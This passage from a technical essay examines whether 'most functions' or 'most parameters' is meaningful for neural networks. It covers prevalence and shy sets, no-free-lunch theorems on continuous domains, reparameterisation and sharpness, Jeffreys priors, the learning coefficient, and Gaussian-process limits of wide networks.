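Keeping the independence and discarding only the worst functions does not fix this. Alabert and colleagues show that if the values are independent and the random function is measurable, a weak condition that allows it to be integrated over inputs, then the value at almost every input isn't random. Suppose the values are bounded, and let f be the random function after subtracting the mean at each input. The variance of the integral of f from 0 to t is the double integral of the expected value of f(s)f(r). Independence makes this expectation zero unless s = r, and the line s = r has no area, so the variance is zero for every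 t. The integral of f is therefore zero over every such interval, which means f is zero almost everywhere. Similarly, on a grid of k inputs, the average of k independent uniform values has variance 1/(12k), which approaches zero as k grows.

The product measure would be useless as a prior for learning even if one accepted such functions. A function's values at different inputs are independent, so knowing them at a million inputs leaves the value at any other input uniform on [0, 1].

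### Prevalence, or "almost every" without a measure

Hunt and colleagues only distinguish negligible sets of functions from all others, rather than assigning a size to every set. A set S is shy if some probability measure, confined to a compact set, gives probability zero to S and to every shifted copy of S. Any subset of a shy set is also shy, and the complement of a shy set is called prevalent. Hunt and colleagues say that "almost every" function has a property when the functions with that property form a prevalent set.

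The condition on shifts is needed because a measure confined to a short line segment gives probability zero to any set that the segment misses, even a very large one. If a set is large, though, some shift of it will usually cover part of the segment. In finite dimensions, the shy sets are exactly the sets of zero volume. In infinite dimensions, shy sets still behave like zero-volume sets in several ways. For example, a countable union of shy sets is shy, and no shy set contains a ball.

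Hunt and colleagues learned after publication that Jens Peter Reus Christensen had introduced "Haar zero sets" in 1972. In separable spaces, Christensen's definition is equivalent to theirs.

The usual way to prove that a property is prevalent is to find a probe, a finite-dimensional family of functions such that, for every function f, the property holds for f + p for almost every p in the family, in the ordinary sense of volume. For example, almost every continuous function on [0, 1] has a non-zero integral. The constants are a one-dimensional probe for this property, because for any f, the integral of f + c is zero for only one value of c.

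Almost every continuous function is also nowhere differentiable, meaning that its graph has no slope at any point. A one-dimensional probe cannot prove this. If g is the function we add in varying amounts, let f(x) = −x g(x). Then f + λg equals (λ − x) g(x), which has a slope at x = λ, so every λ between 0 and 1 fails. The proof instead uses two functions g and h such that λg + μh is nowhere differentiable unless λ and μ are both zero. For any f, the set of pairs (λ, μ) for which f + λg + μh has a slope somewhere has zero area.

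Prevalence resembles "with probability one" but does not imply it. *Some Genericity Analyses in Nonparametric Statistics* (Stinchcombe, 2002) shows that, on the function spaces in question, every probability measure gives probability one to some shy set, which is a set that prevalence treats as negligible. Any procedure for generating random functions therefore has a shy set that contains its output with probability one.

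Hunt and colleagues prove that compact sets are shy in infinite dimensions. Let S be compact, and let T be the set of all functions α(x − y), where α is a number and x and y belong to S. The functions in T with α between −N and N form a compact set, so T is a countable union of compact sets. By Baire's theorem, such a union cannot fill an infinite-dimensional space, so some function v lies outside T. If a line in the direction of v met S at two points, v would be a multiple of their difference and would belong to T. Each such line therefore meets S at most once, so a uniform distribution on a segment in the direction of v gives probability zero to S and all its shifts, which makes S shy.

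For any probability measure on the space and any ε > 0, some compact set has probability greater than 1 − ε. Taking ε = ½, ⅓, ¼, … gives countably many compact sets whose union is shy but has probability 1.

Stinchcombe also describes how far random draws stay from almost every function. A sequence of radii can shrink to zero as slowly as we like, and a sequence of sample sizes can grow as fast as we like. For almost every function f, in the sense of prevalence, there is still, with probability one, a stage after which no sample contains a function within the current radius of f.

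### The functions that networks compute

Suppose a network has a fixed architecture with n weights, a continuous activation function, and inputs from a compact set, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The weight settings in which no weight exceeds N in absolute value form a closed, bounded cube in n dimensions, which is compact. A small change in the weights causes a small change in the function, even at the input where the output changes most, so the parameter-function map is continuous. Continuous maps send compact sets to compact sets, so the functions that these weight settings compute also form a compact set.

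Letting N run through the positive integers covers every weight setting of the architecture. For a given activation function, there are only countably many finite architectures, of any width and depth. The functions computed by all finite networks with that activation therefore form a countable union of compact sets, which is shy. This union is also topologically negligible, because each compact set is closed and contains no ball, so a generic function in the topological sense lies outside it. Stinchcombe uses a similar compactness argument for networks and notes that it doesn't need a continuous activation when distances are based on average error.

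Yet the same set is dense in function space, much as the fractions are dense in the real numbers. By the universal approximation theorems, networks with ReLU, tanh or any other continuous non-polynomial activation can approximate every continuous function arbitrarily closely.

A statement about almost every function therefore gives no information about networks. Almost every continuous function on [0, 1] is nowhere differentiable, while a finite ReLU network with one input is differentiable everywhere except at finitely many kinks. The statement that almost no function is computable by a finite network concerns only exact equality, since finite networks can approximate every continuous function on [0, 1] to within 0.01.

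This conclusion does not require continuous inputs. Functions on a grid of k inputs form a k-dimensional space with ordinary volume, but the functions that a ReLU or tanh network with one output and fewer than k weights can compute occupy zero volume in it. A uniform distribution over any bounded region of this space therefore assigns zero probability to the set of functions the network can compute. Language models are an extreme case because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (pieces of text) allows about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens, far more than any model has weights.

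### Estimators and priors that "almost always" fail

The problem remains if approximation error is allowed but has to shrink on a schedule. Stinchcombe considers methods that estimate an unknown target function using ever larger families of functions, such as networks with more and more hidden units. A target meets the schedule r₁, r₂, … if, from some n onwards, the nth family contains a function whose distance from the target is at most a fixed multiple of rₙ. For any schedule that tends to zero, the targets that meet it form a shy set. The result covers Fourier series, splines, kernel methods and neural networks, and it concerns approximation error alone, before accounting for noise in the data.

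For almost every target, the error falls too slowly to meet even an extremely slow schedule. One such schedule is 1/log₁₀ n, where n is the number of hidden units. It requires the error to fall from 0.1 to 0.01 only as the network grows from 10¹⁰ units to 10¹⁰⁰.

The intuition comes from finite dimensions. In a k-dimensional space, the points within ε of a d-dimensional subspace fill a fraction of the unit ball on the order of ε^(k−d), which is about 10⁻⁹⁰ for ε = 0.1, d = 10 and k = 100. In a function space k has no upper limit, so a low-dimensional family takes up a negligible share of the space even with a small margin around it.

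Theorems that guarantee a rate of convergence usually assume that the target is smooth. Stinchcombe's result implies that any assumption that guarantees a rate restricts the targets to a shy set. This remains true if we start with a space of smooth functions, because the result also applies within that space. If we instead define the space to contain only the targets that meet the rate, a sequence of them can converge to a function outside the space, so a proof that the estimates approach the truth would have to assume that the truth lies inside it.

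Stinchcombe's other main result concerns priors. Suppose someone observes independent draws from an unknown distribution, say over the whole numbers, and updates a prior over the possible distributions by Bayes' rule. If the true distribution gives every whole number positive probability, then for a prevalent set of priors, the posterior never settles on it, with probability one. Instead, the posterior puts nearly all its probability on each region of the space of distributions again and again, including regions far from the truth. This happens even for priors that rule out no region in advance. David Freedman had shown in 1965 that such behaviour is topologically generic, and Stinchcombe writes that he had hoped it would be rare in the sense of prevalence.

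Stinchcombe gives an example of how a result of this kind can mislead. Suppose a statistical method works only when a population's mean equals its standard deviation. Those cases form a diagonal line in the plane of all possible means and standard deviations, so the method "almost always" fails. This is irrelevant if the data come from a process that always lies on the diagonal. He also describes a class of priors over distributions on the whole numbers, the tail-free priors, in which large observations carry no information about the probabilities of smaller ones. Within a small enough class of this kind, the well-behaved priors are the prevalent ones.

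The prior induced by a network's initial weights is one particular prior, so a theorem about almost every prior doesn't settle whether it leads to good inferences. That depends on the prior's properties and on the task. Stinchcombe still concludes from his results that seemingly minor details of a prior can matter a great deal in infinite dimensions, rather than dismissing the results as artefacts of too large a space. The sine series above shows the same sensitivity.

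### No-free-lunch theorems on continuous domains

The no-free-lunch theorems rely on uniform averages over functions. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for good values of an unknown function, such as its minimum, by evaluating it at one input after another. These algorithms never repeat an input, and they can use the values seen so far to choose the next one. If there are finitely many inputs and possible values, and all functions are equally likely, then the sequence of observed values has the same distribution for every algorithm, so no algorithm does better on average than blind search.

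The proof uses the fact that a uniform distribution over all tables of values is equivalent to choosing the value at each input independently and uniformly. Observing some values therefore gives no information about the others. This independence also prevents a learner from generalizing. If all 2¹²⁸ labellings of the 128 strings of seven bits are equally likely, then after seeing 127 labels, each possible value of the last one still has probability 1/2.

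In *Continuous lunches are free!* (2007), Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud examined what replaces the uniform distribution when inputs are continuous. They concluded that the no-free-lunch theorem does not hold on continuous domains. For countably infinite domains, they found that the natural extension of the theorem fails, but some non-trivial distributions over functions still make all search methods perform equally.

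*Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) cites the continuous result as proof that "continuous free lunches exist", and gives an example in which an efficient algorithm finds the minimum of a simple two-dimensional function in four steps. The example shows that an algorithm can exploit the shape of one easy function, which is consistent with the finite theorem, but it gives no information about an average over functions.

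Alabert and colleagues object that the number of inputs is not the cause. The product measure from earlier in this section has independent, identically distributed values at every point of a continuous domain, and all search algorithms perform equally under it. They also perform equally on a random constant function, which takes the same unknown value everywhere. Auger and Teytaud exclude the product measure by requiring the random function to be measurable, and they exclude the constant functions with a further condition on its median. Alabert and colleagues accept the theorem but find a gap in its proof, where the randomness of the function gets mixed up with that of the algorithm.

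Alabert and colleagues then prove their own version: if a random function on [0, 1] is measurable, has finite variance and gives all algorithms equal performance, its values at any two inputs are equal with probability one. An algorithm can start with any two inputs, so equal performance requires the values at every pair of inputs to have the same correlation, however far apart the inputs are. Measurability forces the correlation towards 1 as the inputs approach each other, so the common correlation must be 1. This proof assumes equal performance by every possible criterion. Alabert and colleagues leave open whether other random functions would qualify if the only criterion were the lowest value found so far.

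Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, goes further and calls it a misconception that no-free-lunch fails on continuous domains. Vose relies on earlier work with Jonathan Rowe and Alden Wright, which states the theorem in terms of sets of functions instead of probabilities. Roughly, all algorithms perform equally over a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging the inputs of any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. This holds for any domain, finite or infinite.

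Vose then shows why measurability conflicts with this condition. A function on [0, 1] is measurable if, for every threshold q, the inputs where it exceeds q form a set with a well-defined length. If a measurable function isn't constant almost everywhere, some threshold q splits its inputs into two sets of positive length, one where the value exceeds q and one where it doesn't. Some subsets of [0, 1] have no well-defined length, and a permutation of the inputs can place the values above q exactly on such a subset, which makes the permuted function non-measurable. A set of measurable functions that is closed under permutation can therefore contain only functions that are constant almost everywhere.

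The two sides' mathematics is compatible, but they disagree about which functions should be included. Vose considers measurability an artificial restriction that the theorem doesn't need. The restriction hardly seems artificial for the study of networks, since every function computed by a network with continuous activations is continuous and therefore measurable. An average that comes out equal only if non-measurable functions are included is taken mostly over functions that no such network can approximate.

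When equal performance fails under some measure, at least two algorithms get different results under that measure. The theorem does not show which is better or by how much, and it gives no reason to think that gradient descent on a network is among the better ones. Alabert and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a search algorithm because it did well on a benchmark should also study which features the benchmark's functions share and how those features help the algorithm.

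## How the choice of parameters changes what counts as most

A probability distribution over weights determines one over functions, but which one depends on how the weights enter the function. Take the functions f(x) = sx, with a slope s between −1 and 1. The slope can be a single weight, a product of two weights, s = ab, or a product of three, s = abc, as in a stack of linear layers with one unit each. If every weight lies between −1 and 1, all three versions compute exactly the same set of functions. But if we draw each weight independently and uniformly from that interval, the probability of a slope smaller than 0.1 in size is 10% with one weight, about 33% with two, and about 60% with three.

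With one weight, the probability is 0.1. With two, only the sizes |a| and |b| matter, and both are uniform between 0 and 1. If |a| is below 0.1, the product is below 0.1 whatever b is. If |a| has a larger value u, then |b| must be below 0.1/u, which has probability 0.1/u. Adding the two cases gives

P(|ab| < 0.1) = 0.1 + ∫ (0.1/u) du, from u = 0.1 to 1, = 0.1 × (1 + ln 10) ≈ 0.33

Repeating the step for a third weight gives

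P(|abc| < 0.1) = 0.1 × (1 + ln 10 + (ln 10)²/2) ≈ 0.60

With one or two weights, most of these functions have a slope of at least 0.1. With three, most have a smaller slope. The probability of a slope below 0.1 is 0.1 times a partial sum of the series for e^(ln 10) = 10, and each further weight adds the next term, so the probability approaches 1. With enough weights, nearly every random network computes a function close to zero, although the set of available functions is the same as for a single weight.

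### Moving a measure and choosing a new one

People use "changing the parameters" for two different operations. One of them describes the same random weights in new coordinates. If the weights θ have density p(θ), and ψ = φ(θ) are new coordinates given by a smooth one-to-one map φ, then the density of ψ is

q(ψ) = p(θ) × |det(∂θ/∂ψ)|

With many weights, the determinant replaces the stretching factor |dw/dv| from the first section, and using it to convert a density likewise changes no probability. For example, let the slope s be uniform on [−1, 1] and let t = s³. Then |s| < 0.1 exactly when |t| < 0.001, so both ranges have probability 0.1.

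The other operation is to treat the new coordinates as uniform, which introduces a new measure that the change of coordinates does not justify. If t is uniform on [−1, 1], the slope is below 0.1 in absolute value with probability 0.001, a hundredth of the earlier probability.

Drawing a and b uniformly also imposes a new measure on slopes. The original uniform measure on slopes corresponds to more than one measure on the weights, because many pairs (a, b) have the same product. For example, we can get a uniform slope by fixing a at 1 and drawing b uniformly, or by drawing both weights independently from the density 1/(2√(π ln(1/|w|))) on [−1, 1]. A measure on weights determines a measure on functions, but different measures on weights can determine the same one.

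The two operations are easy to confuse. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that two common "parametrisations" of wide networks, which scale the weights differently with width, are different models with different priors.

### Sharp and flat minima

Many arguments about volume in parameter space start from flatness. A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss stays low in a wide region around it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. The weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely, so their description can be shorter, which suggests less overfitting according to an old argument about description length. Researchers often measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue or the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

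*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that one can change these numbers in a ReLU network without changing the function. The paper applied the rescaling symmetry from the first section to whole layers, multiplying all weights of one layer by a positive number α and dividing those of the next by α. The effect is easy to calculate for the product ab, which has the same symmetry. Suppose the loss is (ab − 0.25)² and the weights can now take any value. At every minimum, the trace of the Hessian is 2(a² + b²). It is 1 at a = b = 0.5 and about 50 at a = 5, b = 0.05, yet both networks compute 0.25x.

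For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues prove that for every minimum with a non-zero Hessian, another minimum computes the same function and has a Hessian whose largest eigenvalue is as large as we like. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. If the Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, rescaling can make at least r − n eigenvalues exceed any chosen bound.

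Another common measure is the largest rise in loss within a small distance ε of the minimum. This measure can be inflated by shrinking the first layer until its norm is ε. Setting that layer to zero then stays within distance ε and makes the network compute a constant function, which usually has a high loss.

Sharp minima can generalise as well as flat ones, since every good minimum has sharp copies that compute the same function. Flatness may still be informative about the minima that training reaches. Dinh and colleagues mention the empirical finding that, among these minima, the ones that generalise well tend to be flatter. In the example above, rescaling also cannot make a minimum arbitrarily flat. Because a² + b² is never less than 2|ab|, the trace cannot fall below 1, so the sharpness of the flattest copy is fixed for that function and architecture.

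Their other argument uses new coordinates instead of a symmetry. The loss (w² − 1)² from an earlier section has second derivative 8 at both of its minima, w = 1 and w = −1. If we describe the weight by η = e^w instead, the second derivative at a minimum is multiplied by (dw/dη)² = 1/η². It becomes 8/e² ≈ 1.1 at the first minimum and 8e² ≈ 59 at the second. The minima are equally sharp in w, but their sharpness in η differs by a factor of about 55. Using e^(−w) would reverse which one is sharper.

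### What a metric fixes

Kristiadi and colleagues reply that this inconsistency comes from leaving out the metric, the rule that gives the length of a small step at each point of parameter space. Using w without specifying a metric implicitly assumes that a step dw has length |dw|. In terms of η, the same step has length |dη|/η, so the squared-length factor is 1/η², not 1. Dividing the second derivative by this factor gives 8 at both minima again.

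With many weights, the metric is a matrix G, and the corrected quantity is G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian. For any metric, the trace, determinant and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H at a minimum don't depend on the coordinates, provided that G is transformed along with H. Kristiadi and colleagues similarly show that the peak of a density doesn't depend on the coordinates if the density is measured against the volume that the metric defines, which matters for claims about the most probable function.

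They also show what goes wrong otherwise. They trained a network and estimated its marginal likelihood, the average of the likelihood over the prior, which people use to compare models. They then rewrote the same network with weight normalisation, which describes each weight vector by a length and a direction, and naively repeated the calculation. The fit to the data was identical, but the logarithm of the estimate fell from −212.7 to −227.1, which means the estimate itself shrank by a factor of almost two million.

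The correction addresses only one of the two arguments. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries to future work, and their correction changes nothing for the product ab. The points (0.5, 0.5) and (5, 0.05) have the same product but are different points in the same space, so if the metric is the ordinary one, the trace is still 1 at the first and 50 at the second.

The metric is also a choice. Someone who measures length by steps in η will find one minimum 55 times sharper than the other in every coordinate system. Kristiadi and colleagues find a similar effect with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps. The minima Adam reaches are much sharper in the metric it implicitly uses than in the ordinary metric.

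One way to avoid choosing a metric by hand is to derive it from the network's predictions. The Fisher information matrix F measures how fast the predicted probabilities change as the weights move, so a step that barely changes the predictions counts as short. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses F as the metric and proves that the resulting sharpness does not change under smooth maps of the weights that preserve the function. The paper also cites Nikolai Čencov's theorem that the Fisher metric is the only metric on a family of probability distributions that respects sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data that lose no information about the parameters.

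The proof requires F to be invertible, but in overparameterised networks it is not. For the product ab, with input 1 and noise of variance 1, F has the rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), so its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0. Damping, the usual remedy, adds a small constant to the diagonal of F. Adding 0.1 here gives a sharpness of 1.67 at (0.5, 0.5) and 1.99 at (5, 0.05). The gap is much smaller than before, but the invariance is no longer exact.

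Recent work on sharpness uses measures with different degrees of invariance. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, which are both invariant under reparameterisation, at least for suitable architectures. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure based on how evenly the eigenvalues of the Hessian are spread. According to the paper, rescaling ReLU weights leaves this measure unchanged, but a nonlinear change of coordinates does not. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) pairs four measures of sharpness with four of complexity. Only one of the complexity measures, the size of the network's centred outputs, is fully independent of the parameterisation, because it is computed from the function. It therefore carries no information about how much parameter space the function fills.

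Invariance alone doesn't make a measure useful. A measure that gives every network the same value is invariant, but it can't tell networks apart. *Rényi Sharpness* calls invariance necessary but not sufficient for studying how sharpness relates to generalisation.

### Regions of infinite volume

Skipping curvature and comparing the volumes of whole regions where the network behaves in nearly the same way also fails. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers lies in a connected region of infinite volume where the loss is almost constant.

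When the slope is the product ab, the pairs (a, b) with a > 0 and a slope between 0.2 and 0.3 form a strip along a hyperbola. At a given a, the strip has height 0.1/a, so its area between a = 1 and a = 10 is 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23. Each further tenfold range of a adds the same area, so the total is infinite. The strip for slopes between 0.7 and 0.8 also has infinite area, so the ratio of the two areas is undefined.

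When the two layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling also changes the volume of a region of parameter space. Multiplying the first layer's n₁ weights by α and dividing the second layer's n₂ weights by α multiplies the volume by α^(n₁ − n₂). For a network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units, one output and no biases, n₁ is 50 and n₂ is 5. Setting α = 2 maps any region to one whose networks compute exactly the same functions but which has 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, times the volume.

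Confining the weights to a box makes all volumes finite, but their relative sizes depend on the size of the box. If a and b are uniform on [−R, R], the density of the slope ab at s is proportional to ln(R²/|s|). Slopes near 0.01 are 6.6 times as likely as slopes near 0.5 when R = 1, but 1.3 times as likely when R = 1,000.

### Looking for a measure that is not arbitrary

The initialisation distribution is the obvious candidate for a prior. It gives claims about untrained networks a definite meaning, but its shape and width are conventions chosen to make training work well. In the example with three factors, suppose we draw each weight from [−2, 2] instead of [−1, 1]. Among networks whose slope still lies between −1 and 1, the share with a slope between −0.1 and 0.1 drops from 60 to 29 per cent, so most of these networks again have steeper slopes. The initialisation distribution also describes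 networks only before training.

The Jeffreys prior removes the dependence on coordinates. Its density is proportional to √(det F), and Kristiadi and colleagues describe it as the uniform distribution with respect to volume in the Fisher metric. When the slope s is the only weight and the noise is Gaussian, F is the same for every s, so the prior is uniform in s. In the coordinate t = s³, F is multiplied by (ds/dt)², so the prior density is multiplied by |ds/dt|. This is also the factor in the change-of-variables formula, so starting from t gives the same 10 per cent for small slopes.

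The Jeffreys prior depends on the distribution of inputs, however. For example, the function σ(x − b) is zero up to b and rises with slope 1 after it, with b between 0 and 1. Moving b changes the output only for inputs above b, so F is proportional to the share of inputs there. If the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the prior probability that b is below ½ is 0.65. If they are uniform on [0, 2], it is 0.54. The prior's total can also be infinite, as it is for a slope that can take any real value.

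A worse problem for actual networks is that det F can be zero everywhere, as it is for the product ab. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) defines the functional dimension at a weight setting as, roughly, the number of independent ways in which tiny changes to the weights can change the function. In every architecture with at least one hidden layer, this number is smaller than the number of weights because of the rescaling symmetry. Some directions in parameter space therefore leave all predictions unchanged, so F has no inverse and the formula for the Jeffreys prior gives a density of zero wherever F is defined.

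It seems natural to repair this by measuring Fisher volume on the set of functions instead of the weights. For the slopes, the repair works, and the answer is 10 per cent for any number of factors. ReLU networks don't allow it in general, because their functional dimension varies from place to place. Grigsby and colleagues give an example with one input, two hidden ReLU units and a ReLU output:

f(x) = σ(eσ(ax + b) + fσ(cx + d) + g)

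The network has seven parameters. When d is negative and the other six are positive, the graph is level at height g, bends upwards at −b/a, and bends again at −d/c. Five numbers determine it: the positions of the two bends, the two slopes and the starting height. When c and f are positive and the other five are negative, the first hidden unit never affects the output. The graph is zero up to a single bend and then a straight line, so two numbers determine it.

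Each case fixes the signs of all seven parameters, so it has probability 1/128 if we draw the parameters independently from distributions symmetric around zero, such as Gaussians. The two-number family is therefore as likely as the five-number family, even though its five-dimensional volume is zero, just as a line has no volume in space. No single notion of volume on the functions of this small network matches the probabilities that random weights give them.

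With a finite training set, the redundancy is larger still. Grigsby and colleagues note that the functional dimension on a set of examples is at most the number of examples times the number of outputs. A network with 1,000,000 weights, one output and 10,000 training examples therefore has at least 990,000 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the training outputs unchanged to first order.

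A third idea is to let the symmetries determine the measure by requiring a region and its rescaled copies to have the same probability. No probability measure on non-zero weights can satisfy this. We can group the weight settings by the length of one hidden unit's incoming weight vector, with groups for lengths from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and so on, and likewise downwards from 1. Rescaling by 2 takes each group to the next, so all groups have the same probability. Since there are infinitely many disjoint groups, that probability must be zero, but then the total would be zero instead of one. The proof that regions of equal behaviour have infinite volume uses a similar sequence of disjoint copies.

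We could remove the redundancy by fixing the length of each incoming weight vector at 1 and moving the scale into the outgoing weights. If the inputs look the same in every direction, a uniform distribution over directions is reasonable. But we would still have to choose a distribution for the outgoing weights. Symmetry under reordering hidden units doesn't determine it, because any distribution satisfies that symmetry if we draw each unit's weights independently from the same distribution.

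Networks can also have symmetries that no general rule covers. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) report in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that some ReLU networks have no symmetries beyond reordering neurons and rescaling their weights, while others have additional, hidden symmetries. Some functions therefore still correspond to more parameter settings than others after the redundancy from reordering and rescaling is removed.

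### The learning coefficient

Volumes change with the coordinates, but the rate at which they shrink often doesn't. Take a minimum of the loss and let V(c) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than c. As Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain, a result of Sumio Watanabe implies that, under fairly general conditions, as c approaches zero,

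V(c) ≈ K × c^λ × (ln(1/c))^(m − 1)

where K is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and m, a positive whole number, is its multiplicity. With m = 1, the logarithm drops out and V(c) is proportional to c^λ.

If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of radius √c, its area is πc, and λ is 1. With d weights and a Hessian of full rank, λ is d/2. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, λ is only ¼, so the region shrinks far more slowly as c falls. Halving the tolerance c divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying the region takes about λ more bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses λ in this way, to measure how far one can compress a model.

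The learning coefficient λ also appears in Bayesian inference. Among minima that fit n training examples equally well, the posterior probability near each one is, to leading order, proportional to n^(−λ). If one minimum has λ = 10 and another has λ = 12, then at n = 10,000 the first is favoured by a factor of 10,000² = 10⁸. This factor leaves out the constants K, which can easily outweigh it. If K is 10²⁰ times larger for the second minimum, the first becomes more probable only when n exceeds 10¹⁰.

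Lau and colleagues prove that λ and m don't change under a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Near the minimum, the local stretching factor of such a map stays between two positive constants, so the new volume lies between two fixed multiples of the old one. This can change K but not the exponent. For the same reason, replacing ordinary volume with any smooth prior that is positive at the minimum leaves λ unchanged, so Gaussian priors of all widths give the same λ.

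Adding redundant weights makes no difference either, under suitable conditions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) shows this for maps that locally look like a projection, which drops some coordinates and keeps the rest. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) gives the simple cases of a weight that has no effect and a weight replaced by the sum of two weights.

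λ can change if the inverse of the coordinate change is not smooth. With a target slope of 0 and loss s², where s is the slope, the slopes within tolerance c form an interval of length 2√c, so λ is ½. In the coordinate t = s³, whose inverse has an infinite derivative at zero, the loss is |t|^(2/3) and λ is 3/2. If the slope is instead the cube of a new weight, s = u³, λ is 1/6. With a target slope of 0.5, λ is ½ in all three cases, because these maps are smooth in both directions there.

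When the slope is a product of weights and the target slope is 0, adding factors changes only the multiplicity m. With one, two or three factors, λ stays at ½, but m is 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The following table gives the probability that the slope is within a given distance of 0 when all weights are drawn uniformly from [−1, 1].

| Distance from 0 | One weight | Two weights | Three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
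| 0.1 | 10% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 5.6% | 16% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |

If λ alone determined the volumes, every column would fall by a factor of 10 from row to row, but the last column falls by factors of only 3.7 and 5.1. Estimating λ from that column's first two rows would give 0.28 instead of 0.5. The exponent is the same for all three versions, so it does not reveal the difference between 10 and 60 per cent.

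For a target slope of 0.5, the multiplicity is 1 for any number of factors. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) proves a general result of this kind using the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways that tiny changes to the weights can change the outputs. If the functional dimension is k at every weight setting that computes a given function, and k is the highest value possible in that architecture, then λ is k/2 and the multiplicity is 1 under the paper's smoothness conditions. A product of two weights with a target slope of 0 doesn't meet the requirement on k, because a tiny change to either weight has no first-order effect at a = b = 0.

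In practice, researchers have to estimate λ from small but finite perturbations. Lau and colleagues sample weight settings near a trained network, favoring those with low loss, and calculate λ from the average rise in loss. In networks without activation functions, whose true λ is known, the estimates were accurate for up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on a standard set of small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (a setting that carries over part of each previous step) gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The true λ of ResNet18 is unknown, so these estimates are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

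*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates local volumes directly instead of estimating their exponent. These estimates include the constant K, so they depend on the chosen measure.

### Why the architecture still matters

The learning coefficient is independent of smooth coordinates on a given model, but a different model can assign the same function a different value. Lau and colleagues construct an extreme case, partly in response to a criticism by Joar Skalse. Let f₁ be a simple function, such as f₁(x) = x, and f₂ a complex one, such as a random lookup table. A single weight w between 0 and 1 mixes them:

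f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

If the target is f₁, the loss near w = 1 is proportional to (1 − w⁸)², which is approximately 64(1 − w)², so λ is ½. If the target is f₂, the loss near w = 0 is proportional to w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. Suppose both constants of proportionality are 1 and the tolerance is 10⁻¹⁶. Then the weights within tolerance of the lookup table fill a tenth of the interval, which is about 80 million times as much of it as the weights within tolerance of the simple function fill.

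A preference for low λ therefore cannot by itself explain why networks learn simple functions. The explanation also requires evidence that, in real architectures, functions that are simple by some independent standard have low λ. Lau and colleagues consider this plausible because the weights of a real network work more like a program's source code than like a dial that moves between two fixed functions, but they leave the question open.

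Lžičař gives a less artificial example, in which two models make the same predictions but differ in how those predictions can change. The task is addition modulo p, which means predicting the remainder when a + b is divided by p, for whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1. One model stores separate scores for the p possible answers to each of the p² questions. Adding the same constant to all scores for a question doesn't affect the predicted probabilities, so the predictions can vary in p²(p − 1) independent ways. The other model uses one list of scores for all questions, indexed by how far an answer is from a + b, so its predictions can vary in only p − 1 ways. For p = 11, the counts are 1,210 and 10. λ is half the count, so it is 605 in the first model and 5 in the second, even where both give the same probabilities.

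Restricting or enlarging the model can produce other values. Lžičař proves that the predictions alone do not determine any such dimension. Even a network that uses the shared rule has the larger count if the prior allows each answer to vary separately.

Lžičař also trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units on this task, for p = 5, 7 and 11. All reached 100 per cent accuracy. Tiny weight changes could alter their predictions in 100, 294 and 1,210 independent ways respectively, the same counts as for the lookup table. Untrained networks already had these counts for p = 5 and 7, the only sizes he checked. The counts therefore reflect what the architecture allows and give no evidence about whether training found the shared rule.

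## Infinitely wide networks and the priors they define

Function space has no uniform measure, but random weights induce a probability measure on it. This prior rarely has a simple formula for a network of ordinary size. It becomes simpler as the hidden layers get wider, because the output is then a sum of many small random contributions. Radford Neal showed in the mid-1990s that the limit for one hidden layer is a Gaussian process.

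### Why random weights give a Gaussian process

Take a network with one real input, n hidden ReLU units and one output:

f(x) = [v₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + v₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + … + vₙσ(wₙx + bₙ)] / √n

If all the weights and biases are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, then at a fixed input the n terms are independent and have the same distribution, with mean zero and finite variance. The variance of their sum grows in proportion to n, so dividing by √n keeps the variance of f(x) constant. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of f(x) approaches a Gaussian as n grows.

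A single term is far from Gaussian, since it is exactly zero half the time. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 3 for a Gaussian and 18 for one of these terms at x = 0. With n hidden units, the whole output has kurtosis 3 + 15/n, which is 4.5 for n = 10 and 3.0015 for n = 10,000.

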